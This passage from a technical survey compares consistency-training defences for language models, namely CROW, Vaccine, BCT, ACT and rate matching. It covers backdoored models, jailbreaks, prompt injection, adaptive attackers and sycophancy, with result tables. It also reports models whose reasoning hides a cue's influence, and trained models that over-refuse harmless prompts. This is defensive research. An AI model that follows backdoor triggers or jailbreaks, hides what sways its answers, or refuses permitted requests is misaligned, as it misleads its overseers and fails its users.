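| Refusal, BadNets | 100 | 24.5 | 92 | 92.5 |
| Refusal, Sleeper | 100 | 1.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Code, BadNets | 98 | 2.5 | 98.5 | 95.5 |
| Code, Sleeper | 95 | 0 | 99 | 87 |

CROW removed backdoors on Gemma that ordinary fine-tuning left almost untouched, but on Qwen it did hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The insult backdoors are a poor test because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of them too, so the fall from 65% to 0.53% is less impressive than it looks.

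Some of the failures on Qwen may come from the settings. Kim, Lampos and Drayson used α = 5.5 for refusal, half the value listed in the CROW appendix. But the same weight removed most refusal backdoors from Gemma, so the same α does not work equally well on every model.

Triggers may also differ in whether they disturb the hidden states strongly enough for CROW to detect. In Gemma, the insult trigger moved the hidden states at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the direction that separates triggered from ordinary prompts. Over the layers that NEEDLE edits, the refusal trigger's signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker. The two measurements differ somewhat in method, because for refusal the researchers used the same reply text with and without the trigger so that the difference would not simply reflect refusing. Signal strength also does not fully explain when CROW works, since CROW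 removed the refusal backdoors from Gemma despite the weak signal.

The success on Gemma was also expensive. The next table averages the scores over the six backdoored Gemma models, in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.2 | 72.4 | 43.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.3 | 65.2 | 46.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.0 | 56.9 | 55.2 |

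CROW left the model's knowledge nearly intact but badly damaged its ability to follow instructions and to reason through several steps. The knowledge test may have been less affected because choosing among four answers needs less of the layer-by-layer processing that the penalty discourages. Across these and two other tests, the Qwen models lost an average of 4.5% of their original score, compared with 14.8% for Gemma, but CROW had barely removed the Qwen models' backdoors.

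CROW also made Gemma less safe. It raised the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply by an average of 19.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. For the BadNets refusal backdoor, CROW raised the share from 6.8% to 42.1%.

This damage cannot all be attributed to the consistency term, because CROW's recommended learning rate, 0.001, is five times the rate used for ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison, and a high rate on 100 examples can damage a model by itself. A fair test would use CROW's settings with α = 0. The damage can also lower the measured attack success rate. The evaluation counts an attack as successful if the reply contains certain words, such as "stupid" or "sorry", and a model that has become worse at answering anything may not produce them.

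Das and colleagues found a similar drawback on the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison any share of the training data, whereas most earlier tests poisoned 5% or less. CROW lowered the models' MMLU scores substantially, unlike in the Gemma tests, and the backdoors survived it more often than they survived CleanGen. CleanGen checks each word of a reply against a trusted, clean reference model during writing and replaces suspicious words. It takes a lot of computation, and CROW was designed to work without a reference model.

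### Do smooth layers limit a perturbation's growth?

Min and colleagues justify their loss with the product of the layers' Jacobians. They argue that if neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, each layer is close to the identity and its Jacobian has a spectral norm near 1, so a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks much as it passes through the model. A spectral norm near 1 would have that effect, but similar hidden states don't imply that the norm is near 1.

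Suppose a layer f moves every point in some region by at most τ, so that ‖f(h) − h‖ ≤ τ. Take two points in that region, h for the clean input and h′ for the perturbed one. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(h′) − f(h)‖ ≤ ‖f(h′) − h′‖ + ‖h′ − h‖ + ‖h − f(h)‖ ≤ ‖h′ − h‖ + 2τ

The distance between the two points can therefore grow by at most 2τ in each layer, and by at most 2Lτ over L layers if the states stay inside the region. This limit is additive, whereas a spectral norm near 1 would give a multiplicative limit, under which a very small gap stays very small.

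Suppose a layer acts on a single number, with f(h) = h + 0.01 · sin(1000h). It never moves a point by more than 0.01, but its slope at 0 is 11. Two points at 0 and 0.0001 come out 0.0011 apart, an 11-fold increase that is well within the additive limit of 0.0201. A layer that moves every point only slightly can still have a steep slope, because it can move two neighbouring points in opposite directions. The sharp boundaries between stable regions of hidden states suggest that trained transformers do something similar, though less regularly.

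Even the additive limit does not follow from CROW's loss, because cosine similarity does not depend on length. A layer that multiplies every hidden state by 10 has a consistency loss of zero and a spectral norm of 10. If every hidden state had length 10, a cosine similarity of 0.99 between neighbouring layers would let each layer move a state by about 1.4. The clean and perturbed states could move in opposite directions, so the gap between them could grow by about 2.8 per layer, or about 90 over 32 layers. Two vectors of length 10 are never more than 20 apart, so the limit would rule anything out only if every similarity were above about 0.9995.

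The loss also averages over layer transitions. If 31 of 32 transitions have a cosine distance of 0.005 and one has a distance of 0.4, the average is only 0.017, yet the backdoor might act at that one abrupt layer. A smooth maximum like the one in S²R² would give that layer more weight. Training also measures the loss only at the perturbed points that a single gradient step reaches, while the bound requires small changes between layers throughout a region.

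CROW can also penalise a layer that doesn't amplify perturbations. For example, a layer that rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees preserves all distances between them, but CROW penalises it heavily because the cosine similarity between its input and output is zero.

CROW may still restrain perturbations. Training a transformer's blocks to add less to the residual stream may well lower their Jacobians in practice, since trained blocks are not arbitrary functions. This needs to be measured by following a fixed perturbation through the layers before and after training.

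CROW also does not test the consistency term in the original argument, which penalises the gap between clean and perturbed states. If every layer returned its input unchanged, the perturbed state would stay exactly δ away from the clean one at every layer, yet CROW's loss would be zero. If the layers instead turned the hidden states sharply but brought the clean and perturbed versions together by the end, CROW would penalise the model even though the gap had closed. CROW's ablation shows that a penalty on hidden states can work much better when an attack chooses the points at which to apply it, but it does not show whether penalising the gap would help.

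### Vaccine: perturbing every layer without a penalty

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), a method from the same year, perturbs hidden states for a related purpose but uses no consistency term. Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. *Vaccine* is meant to prevent this during safety training, before anyone has seen the customer's data.

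They safety-trained Llama 2, fine-tuned it on data with varying shares of harmful examples, and measured how far the hidden states for the safety-training prompts had moved, in L2 distance. Both this distance and the rate of harmful answers grew with the share of harmful examples. They call the movement "harmful embedding drift", although by "embedding" they mean the output of each attention layer, which is a hidden state in this report's terms. The input stays the same and only the parameters change. But if fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W to W + W̃, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + W̃x, which affects the later layers like a perturbation W̃x.

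Vaccine prepares the model for such changes. At each step of safety training, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states at every layer, and adds to each layer l the perturbation

δ(l) = ρ · (gradient at layer l) / (length of all the gradients together)

If the gradients at three layers have lengths 3, 4 and 12, their combined length is 13. For ρ = 2, the perturbations have lengths 0.46, 0.62 and 1.85, so the most sensitive layer receives the largest one. The model then trains to give the safe answer with all three perturbations applied. In the template, only the adversarial loss has a nonzero weight.

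When 5% of the customer's examples were harmful, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42.8% of test requests after Vaccine and 52.6% after ordinary safety training. When 20% were harmful, the gap narrowed to 56.6% against 60.0%. These gains are modest, and the model was never very safe. Even before the customer's fine-tuning, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of requests. Vaccine also took about twice the training time and lowered accuracy on the customer's own task by a point or two. Random noise worked less well. With ρ = 2, Vaccine gave 49.0% harmful answers and 93.6% accuracy on the customer's task, while noise that left harmful answers at 56.0% cut accuracy to 73.8%.

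After the customer's fine-tuning, the Vaccine model's hidden states had drifted less than the ordinary model's, although nothing in its objective had penalised drift. This is some indirect evidence that training on perturbed hidden states can keep representations in place, which would make an explicit penalty less necessary. It is indirect because the drift comes from changes to the parameters, not the input, and because a plain L2 distance also depends on how large the hidden states are. Huang and colleagues' measurements show only that drift and the loss of safety training rise together, although they treat drift as the cause.

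The follow-up *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only a selected subset of layers, because perturbing all of them means keeping activations and gradients for the whole model in memory.

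## BCT and ACT: matching a model's outputs or activations across paired prompts

CROW and Vaccine change the vectors inside a model while the text stays the same. Consistency training for chat models instead adds words to the prompt that should not affect the answer, and trains the model to treat the longer prompt like the original. The method does not search for a worst-case perturbation, so it does not test embedding attacks, but one version tests the idea behind the consistency term by penalising the distance between the model's hidden states on the two prompts.

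*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs each clean prompt with a wrapped one that contains the same request plus a misleading cue. Some wrappers invite sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. For example, the clean prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and give two options, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user likes "5". Other wrappers are jailbreaks, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests with a harmful one inside.

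### The two losses

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares outputs. Before training starts, the model answers every clean prompt. Training then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer, y, to the wrapped prompt:

L_BCT = −ln p(y | wrapped prompt)

This has the form of an adversarial loss, with the model's own earlier answer in place of a correct one. It is also a consistency term. Averaged over all the answers that the original model might give to the clean prompt, it equals

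KL( original model on clean prompt ‖ current model on wrapped prompt ) + a constant

The constant is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training cannot change. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the original model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.4 on the wrapped one. The average BCT loss is then 0.88, the sum of a divergence of 0.55 and the constant of 0.33.

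Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues proposed, compares hidden states. With θ for the current parameters and θ₀ for the parameters before training, the loss is

L_ACT = average over layers and matched tokens of ‖ h(θ, wrapped) − h(θ₀, clean) ‖²

In ACT, the clean side comes from a frozen copy of the model and gradients flow only through the wrapped side, which avoids the collapse to a constant output that Altinisik and colleagues described. With the frozen copy, the loss in their one-parameter example becomes (θ(x + δ) − θ₀x)², which is minimized at θ = θ₀x/(x + δ) rather than at zero. This is why Irpan and colleagues could train with a consistency term alone, without a separate clean loss.

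Irpan and colleagues gave the BCT loss a weight of 1 and the ACT loss a weight of 0.0001. The ACT loss is a squared distance summed over thousands of numbers, so its raw value can be large. If two hidden states of 4,096 numbers differ by 0.5 in each, their squared distance is 1,024, which the weight reduces to about 0.1. They report that the same weight worked well across model sizes, and that even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour considerably.

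The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT also needs a rule for pairing their tokens. Matching every token position made training diverge, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts, which was more stable. If the user's opinion comes before the question, this run covers the whole question. If the wrapper adds text at the end, the run may cover only the formatting tokens that close every prompt. Those tokens still attend to everything before them, so their hidden states can reflect the wrapper. ACT reduced the success of jailbreaks that add text at the end, but Irpan and colleagues expected the short run to make it less effective against them.

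### Copying clean activations into the wrapped prompt

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether clean activations would help. This technique records a model's hidden states on one input and writes them over its hidden states on another. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions from MMLU in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%, and patching all layers at all the prompt's tokens raised it to 86%. They concluded that ACT should match activations at every layer, since the cue can still influence the answer through any unpatched layer.

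The 86% from full patching is close to what the model would score without a suggested answer. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of MMLU questions correctly. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, about 13% of its answers would match the suggestion by chance, and 87% would not. Full patching therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect. This is not very surprising, because overwriting every hidden state of the prompt is almost the same as giving the model the clean prompt. The 86% is an upper limit for ACT, and the trained model fell well short of it, at 64%.

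### Sycophancy results

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from three other datasets and tested on MMLU. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that best balanced resisting the user's wrong suggestion with answering correctly. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion.

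| Model | Avoided, untrained | ACT | BCT | Accuracy, untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

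On the four Gemma models, BCT and ACT did about equally well, with gains of 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, BCT gained 3.2 points. ACT gained 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy.

The results also support using the model's own answers as targets. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer its clean-prompt answer over its wrapped-prompt answer, was the best method on Gemma 2 2B. But it made Gemini more sycophantic, and Gemini avoided the suggested answer only 73.0% of the time.

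### Jailbreak results

For jailbreaks, the training data were harmful requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The next table gives two percentages for each model: the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, and the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are written to look like attacks, that the model answered.

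| Model | Attack success, untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless answered, untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

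BCT was a much stronger defence than ACT, but it made the models, especially Gemini, refuse more harmless prompts. Part of that increase comes from how Irpan and colleagues selected the final models, since some other BCT runs lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. They also left out the harmless training examples that developers normally add to prevent unnecessary refusals. ACT barely changed how often the models answered harmless prompts. The test used only 105 of these prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

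ACT's loss applies to the prompt tokens and BCT's to the reply tokens, so a model can be trained on both at once. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination gave an average attack success rate of 6.6% over two test sets, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone and 38.1% for ACT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients dominated because ACT's loss had a very small weight.

### Opposite effects on the hidden states

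Irpan and colleagues also tracked both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. ACT kept the hidden states on the clean and wrapped prompts close together but hardly lowered the BCT loss. BCT lowered its own loss but moved the hidden states further apart. The two models avoided the user's wrong suggestion almost equally often, 73.3% of the time with ACT and 74.0% with BCT.

These results bear on the case for a consistency term. Training the model to give the same answer to both prompts widened the gap between their hidden states. But the wider gap did no visible harm, since BCT matched ACT on sycophancy and beat it on jailbreaks. A model can evidently behave consistently even when its hidden states for the two prompts are far apart, at least for cues like those used in training.

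BCT and ACT may still be more alike than the distances suggest. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods on the same questions. They examined a small group of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. Some of these heads attend to the answer that a cue suggests, and others carry the cue's effect to the model's answer. The heads already play these roles before any consistency training.

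After training, resetting these heads to their clean-prompt values still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. All the methods therefore seem to weaken this route without removing it. ACT did so mainly in layers before these heads, as did BCT on Gemma. On Llama, about a quarter of BCT's effect came from layers after the heads.

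### Matching feed-forward states and attention patterns

ACT compares the hidden states that pass from layer to layer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compare quantities inside the layers instead. Their first method, MLPCT, takes the vector m that a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) computes just after its nonlinear step, and penalises the cosine distance between its clean and wrapped versions:

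L_MLP = average over layers and matched tokens of [ 1 − cos( m(clean), m(wrapped) ) ]

Their second method, AttCT, compares attention weights. For each head and token, these weights form a probability distribution over the earlier tokens, so a divergence is a natural way to compare them:

L_Att = average over layers, heads and matched tokens of JSD( A(clean), A(wrapped) )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint. If a head splits its attention 80 to 20 between two tokens on the clean prompt and 50 to 50 on the wrapped one, the midpoint is 65 to 35 and the JSD is about 0.05. Unlike the KL divergence, JSD is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

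Both methods train only small matrices added to the attention blocks, and the feed-forward weights stay frozen. Switching these matrices off recovers the original model, which supplies the clean reference.

On sycophancy, both methods beat BCT on average across five models. AttCT cut the cue's effect on held-out questions to about 2% of its original size, and MLPCT cut it to 19%. AttCT also gave the largest average improvement on jailbreaks. Three other kinds of misbehaviour produced much worse results:

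| Problem | BCT | Methods that match internal states |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply | Removed the attack's effect completely | No useful training signal |
| The model's replies grow distressed after up to 20 rejections | Fell almost to zero | ACT, MLPCT and AttCT all made it worse |
| Facts about a person lead the model to adopt that person's identity | Removed, with harmless behaviour intact | MLPCT removed it but damaged harmless behaviour, AttCT helped partly and ACT was inconsistent |

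The first failure occurs because masked attention prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. Words that an attacker inserts at the start of the reply come after the prompt, so they cannot change its hidden states. As Gautam, Shah and colleagues explain in a summary they posted online, the clean and wrapped prompt states are already identical, so a loss that compares them has nothing to correct. BCT trains on the reply itself, where the inserted words do have an effect. In the same summary, they recommend matching internal states when each token of the wrapped prompt has a clear counterpart in the clean one, and matching outputs when the misbehaviour develops over a reply or conversation.

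Training against one problem sometimes changed another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT against jailbreaks cut the effect of sycophantic cues to 42% of its original size but barely changed the jailbreak success rate, which went from 49% to 51%. BCT against distress raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%, because a model that learns to stay calm and keep helping under pressure will also keep helping someone who presses it for something dangerous.

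Gautam and colleagues also found that training with any one of ACT, MLPCT and AttCT lowered the losses of the other two, while BCT lowered mostly its own. In Gemma 3 4B, the three internal methods shifted the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction. This fits Irpan and colleagues' finding and does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, who measured which heads carry the remaining errors, not the direction of the shift.

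### ACT and BCT in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so BCT has to train on the whole chain, often thousands of tokens, while ACT still trains only on the end of the prompt. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared the two methods on five reasoning models, testing them against jailbreaks and hidden instructions (prompt injection).

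A reworded harmful request may share no words with the plain one, so ACT matched activations only at about six formatting tokens, which end the user's turn and open the model's reply. Both methods also had a second term, computed on pairs that used the same harmless prompt twice. Since the reference comes from the original model, this term penalises drift from that model on ordinary prompts, much like the proximal term in SMART.

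Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so Shah and colleagues also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding the attacker for each successful attack. A prompt counted as broken if any of the attacker's several attempts worked. The table gives the percentage of prompts broken, counting only those the attacker had not trained on.

| Model | Prompt injection, undefended | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak, undefended | ACT | BCT |
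|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 59.3 | 94.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 97 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 88 | 33 | 57 |

ACT did better than BCT in eight of the ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Its advantage is clearest on jailbreaks. Against prompt injection, neither method made any model safe, and neither had much effect on Gemma 4. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, BCT defended better than ACT against fixed prompt injections (4.4% against ACT's 29.6% on one benchmark) but worse once an attacker could adapt to the defence.

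ACT made models more robust, but it also lowered their MMLU scores more than BCT did. After jailbreak training, scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points with ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 with BCT. ACT's largest drop was on GPT-OSS-20B, from 83.1% to 75.2%. BCT had one severe failure, on Phi-4-reasoning, the only model where it resisted adaptive prompt injection better than ACT. The model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from a prompt-injection benchmark fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.

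These results reverse Irpan and colleagues' ranking on jailbreaks. The two papers used different models, attacks and training data, but one experiment suggests a cause. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply with a jailbreak. The models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained with BCT followed the inserted reasoning. Apparently, BCT had taught models to refuse as the last step of a safe chain of reasoning, whereas ACT had influenced the decision before reasoning began.

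ACT also changed the model in a fairly simple way. In Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states at the matched tokens. Adding a large multiple of this one vector to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply with most of them. The effect was only partial in three of the other four models. At its strongest, the vector also made the original model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. ACT may therefore have moved the hidden states for the disguised request towards those for the plain request mainly by adding a general signal to refuse, rather than by teaching the model to recognise the underlying request. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, found that whether a related form of representation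 matching protects refusal from someone who can edit a model's internals depended on the model and on how they tested it.

### On-policy consistency training

BCT computes its targets once, before training, and the model never practises on the answers it would itself give to a wrapped prompt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes this. At every step, the current model answers the wrapped prompt. The frozen original model then reads the clean prompt and scores each token y_t of that answer by how likely it would have been to write it:

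δ_t = ln p(y_t | wrapped prompt, current model) − ln p(y_t | clean prompt, original model)

Training lowers the average of δ_t, which is the reverse KL divergence. It puts the current model's distribution first, whereas BCT puts the original model's first. In the earlier example, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.4 on the wrapped one. δ is ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, when the model gives the wrong answer, and ln(0.4/0.9), or −0.81, when it gives the right one. The average is 0.75. Because the large positive value falls on the wrong answer, training corrects the errors that the model actually makes.

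On average, three models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time without either training method, 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with the on-policy method. Fixed jailbreak attacks showed no clear difference between the two methods. Against an attacker trained on each model, the on-policy versions resisted about 99% of attacks. For BCT, the paper's abstract reports 87%, but its results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%, which implies 95% resistance and a much smaller advantage for the on-policy method.

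The difference in side effects was larger. After jailbreak training with BCT, GPT-OSS-20B scored below 10% on tests of graduate-level science, instruction following and mathematics, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the same model lost only 2.4 points on MMLU after BCT, so the method does not have to be this destructive. The on-policy method takes more computation, because the model must generate new answers at each step and each answer must be scored. The paper does not compare the on-policy method with ACT.

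### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

Both BCT and ACT constrain more than the behaviour they are meant to fix. BCT's target answers come from clean prompts, so they never mention a cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT made the model less likely to follow a cue. But when a cue still swayed the model to the wrong answer, its written reasoning acknowledged the cue much less often than before BCT, making the cue's influence harder for a reader to detect.

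Their alternative, rate matching (RMCT), compares only how often a behaviour occurs. The model answers each prompt 128 times. If p is the share of answers that follow the cue on the wrapped prompt and q is the share that give the same option on the clean one, each answer to the wrapped prompt earns a reward of

−(p − q) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. The reward ignores the rest of the text, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to hide the cue.

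On cue types absent from the training data, RMCT reduced cue following as much as BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and more on GPT-OSS-20B, and it mostly preserved the models' mentions of the cue. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it used far more computation per question.

### When the plain answer is already wrong

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on the plain prompt, including any mistakes, such as Mistral-7B's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and kept only training prompts on which the model had originally behaved safely. CAT avoids this problem because its refusal target is fixed.

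Filtering is harder when a cue can be right. Suppose a model wrongly answers B to a question, and the user correctly suggests A. BCT then trains the model to keep answering B. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 of the 1,213 cues gave the correct answer. Without the cue, Gemma answered differently in 144 of those cases and Llama in 114.

To measure the damage, Gupta and colleagues took questions the models got wrong without a cue and added a cue to either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. After training with any of the four methods, they followed both far less, and the correct cue lost about as much influence as the wrong one. Two versions of BCT whose targets took account of whether the cue was right did no better, mostly because they weakened the whole effect. Irpan and colleagues' test uses only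 wrong cues, so it cannot detect this loss.

The effect of training also depended heavily on where the cue appeared. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they tested with the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced wrong-cue following by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama slightly more susceptible. Training BCT with cues in several positions helped with cues at the end of the prompt, but it halved BCT's effect on Llama when the cue came first. The models had learned to discount a particular kind of text in a particular place rather than to judge whether a suggestion is correct.

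Africa and Mani trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 models, and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that grows out of narrow harmful training). However, they more often increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani attribute these results to consistency pressure weakening behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthening behaviour that is already stable.

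One way around the limit is to choose a better reference prompt. The on-policy experiments tested questions that conceal a hazard, such as a request for a toddler's snack made with whole cherry tomatoes. The original model saw the question together with the relevant safety fact, while the model in training saw only the question. The three trained models learned to raise such hazards in subject areas outside the training data, but one also began to refuse more harmless questions. The approach still needs a prompt on which the original model behaves correctly, because training copies that behaviour.

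## What the consistency term adds, and how it is weighted against the other losses

BCT and ACT use a consistency term in place of the clean and adversarial losses. TRADES, SMART and CROW add one to a clean loss, and adversarial logit pairing adds one to both a clean and an adversarial loss. When the term is added to other losses, it matters only if it has an effect that they don't.

### When the other losses are already low

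Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.95 both with and without the perturbation. Each loss is then at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Here, both distributions put at least 0.95 on the same answer, so at most 0.05 can differ. In general, if the right answer has probability p on the clean input and p′ on the perturbed one,

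total variation ≤ 1 − min(p, p′) ≤ L_clean + L_adv

because 1 − p is never more than −ln p. Lowering both losses therefore closes the gap between the outputs without any consistency term, at least for the perturbations that the attack finds.

A KL penalty can still be large in this situation. Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.95 on both inputs, but almost all of the remaining 0.05 goes to "fine" on the clean input and to "bad" on the perturbed one, with the other word getting a probability of one in a million each time. The total variation distance is 0.05, but the KL divergence is about 0.54. With TRADES's weight of 6, the penalty is 3.2, about 60 times the clean loss, and it comes entirely from the change in which wrong word gets the leftover probability.

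Results on image datasets fit the argument. On MNIST, where both losses can get low, Zhang and colleagues measured 96.07% accuracy under attack for TRADES and 96.01% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, where the adversarial loss stays high, TRADES was 9.6 percentage points more accurate under attack.

For text, the bound applies to whole replies. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36, so the outputs could differ by as much as 0.64. Most requests also have many good replies, so the loss on any single one stays well above zero. An output penalty therefore adds more in open-ended writing than in classification or in training towards one fixed refusal. It can also be computed on unlabelled data. The bound does not cover hidden states, which can be far apart even when the outputs agree.

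### The methods side by side

The table lists how each method compares two versions of an input. It includes AR-AT, a method for image classifiers introduced in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024). A fixed target comes from a frozen copy of the model, while a moving target comes from the model being trained and changes at every step.

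| Method | Distance | Where | Target | Change to the input | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | L2 | Logits | Moving | PGD on the label loss | 0.5 to 1 |
| TRADES | KL | Output probabilities | Moving | PGD on the KL | 6 |
| SMART | Symmetrised KL | Output probabilities | Moving | One step on the KL | 1 to 5 |
| CreAT | None in training | – | – | Attack on the loss and the hidden state | 0 |
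| CAT | None | – | – | Targeted PGD | 0 |
| CAPO | Squared gap in log-odds, plus an offset | Two replies | Fixed | Targeted PGD | 1 (the whole loss) |
| CROW | Cosine | Neighbouring layers | Moving | One step on the cosine distance | 5.5 or 11 |
| BCT | KL, up to a constant | Reply tokens | Fixed | Added text | 1 |
| ACT | Squared L2 | Hidden states at every layer | Fixed | Added text | 0.0001 |
| AR-AT | Cosine | Late hidden states | Moving, with stop-gradient | PGD on the label loss | 30 or 100 |

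The weights run from 0.0001 to 100, but this does not mean that AR-AT enforces consistency a million times as strongly as ACT.

### Why the weights are not comparable

Take a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each around 1 in size, and suppose a perturbation shifts every number by 0.1. The squared L2 distance is 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41. If the shift is perpendicular to the hidden state, the cosine distance is about 0.005. The effect on the output depends on the rest of the model, but a KL divergence of 0.05 nats would be unremarkable. The same change then contributes these amounts to the loss:

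| Distance | Raw value | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in TRADES | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Cosine, as in AR-AT | 0.005 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Squared L2, as in ACT | 41 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

AR-AT's weight is 300,000 times ACT's, but its contribution is only about 36 times as large. This comparison depends on small choices in the code and on the magnitude of the hidden states. If ACT averaged the squared differences over the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state instead of summing them, the raw value would be 0.01, and a weight of 0.41 would have the same effect as 0.0001 does now. If each number were around 10 instead of 1, the same shift would leave the squared distance at 41 but cut the cosine distance to 0.00005.

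Weighted loss values are also an imperfect guide, because training follows the gradient of the loss, not its value. The constant in BCT's loss, for example, can be a large part of the total but has no gradient. The choice of distance also affects the gradient. When two numbers differ by 0.01, the slope of their squared difference is 0.02 and the slope of their absolute difference is 1, so the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as the gap closes, while that of an absolute penalty stays the same size.

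We therefore need to compare the length of the weighted consistency term's gradient with respect to the parameters to that of the gradient from the other losses. One can measure both on a few batches. If the consistency gradient is a hundredth as long as the other, the consistency term will have little effect.

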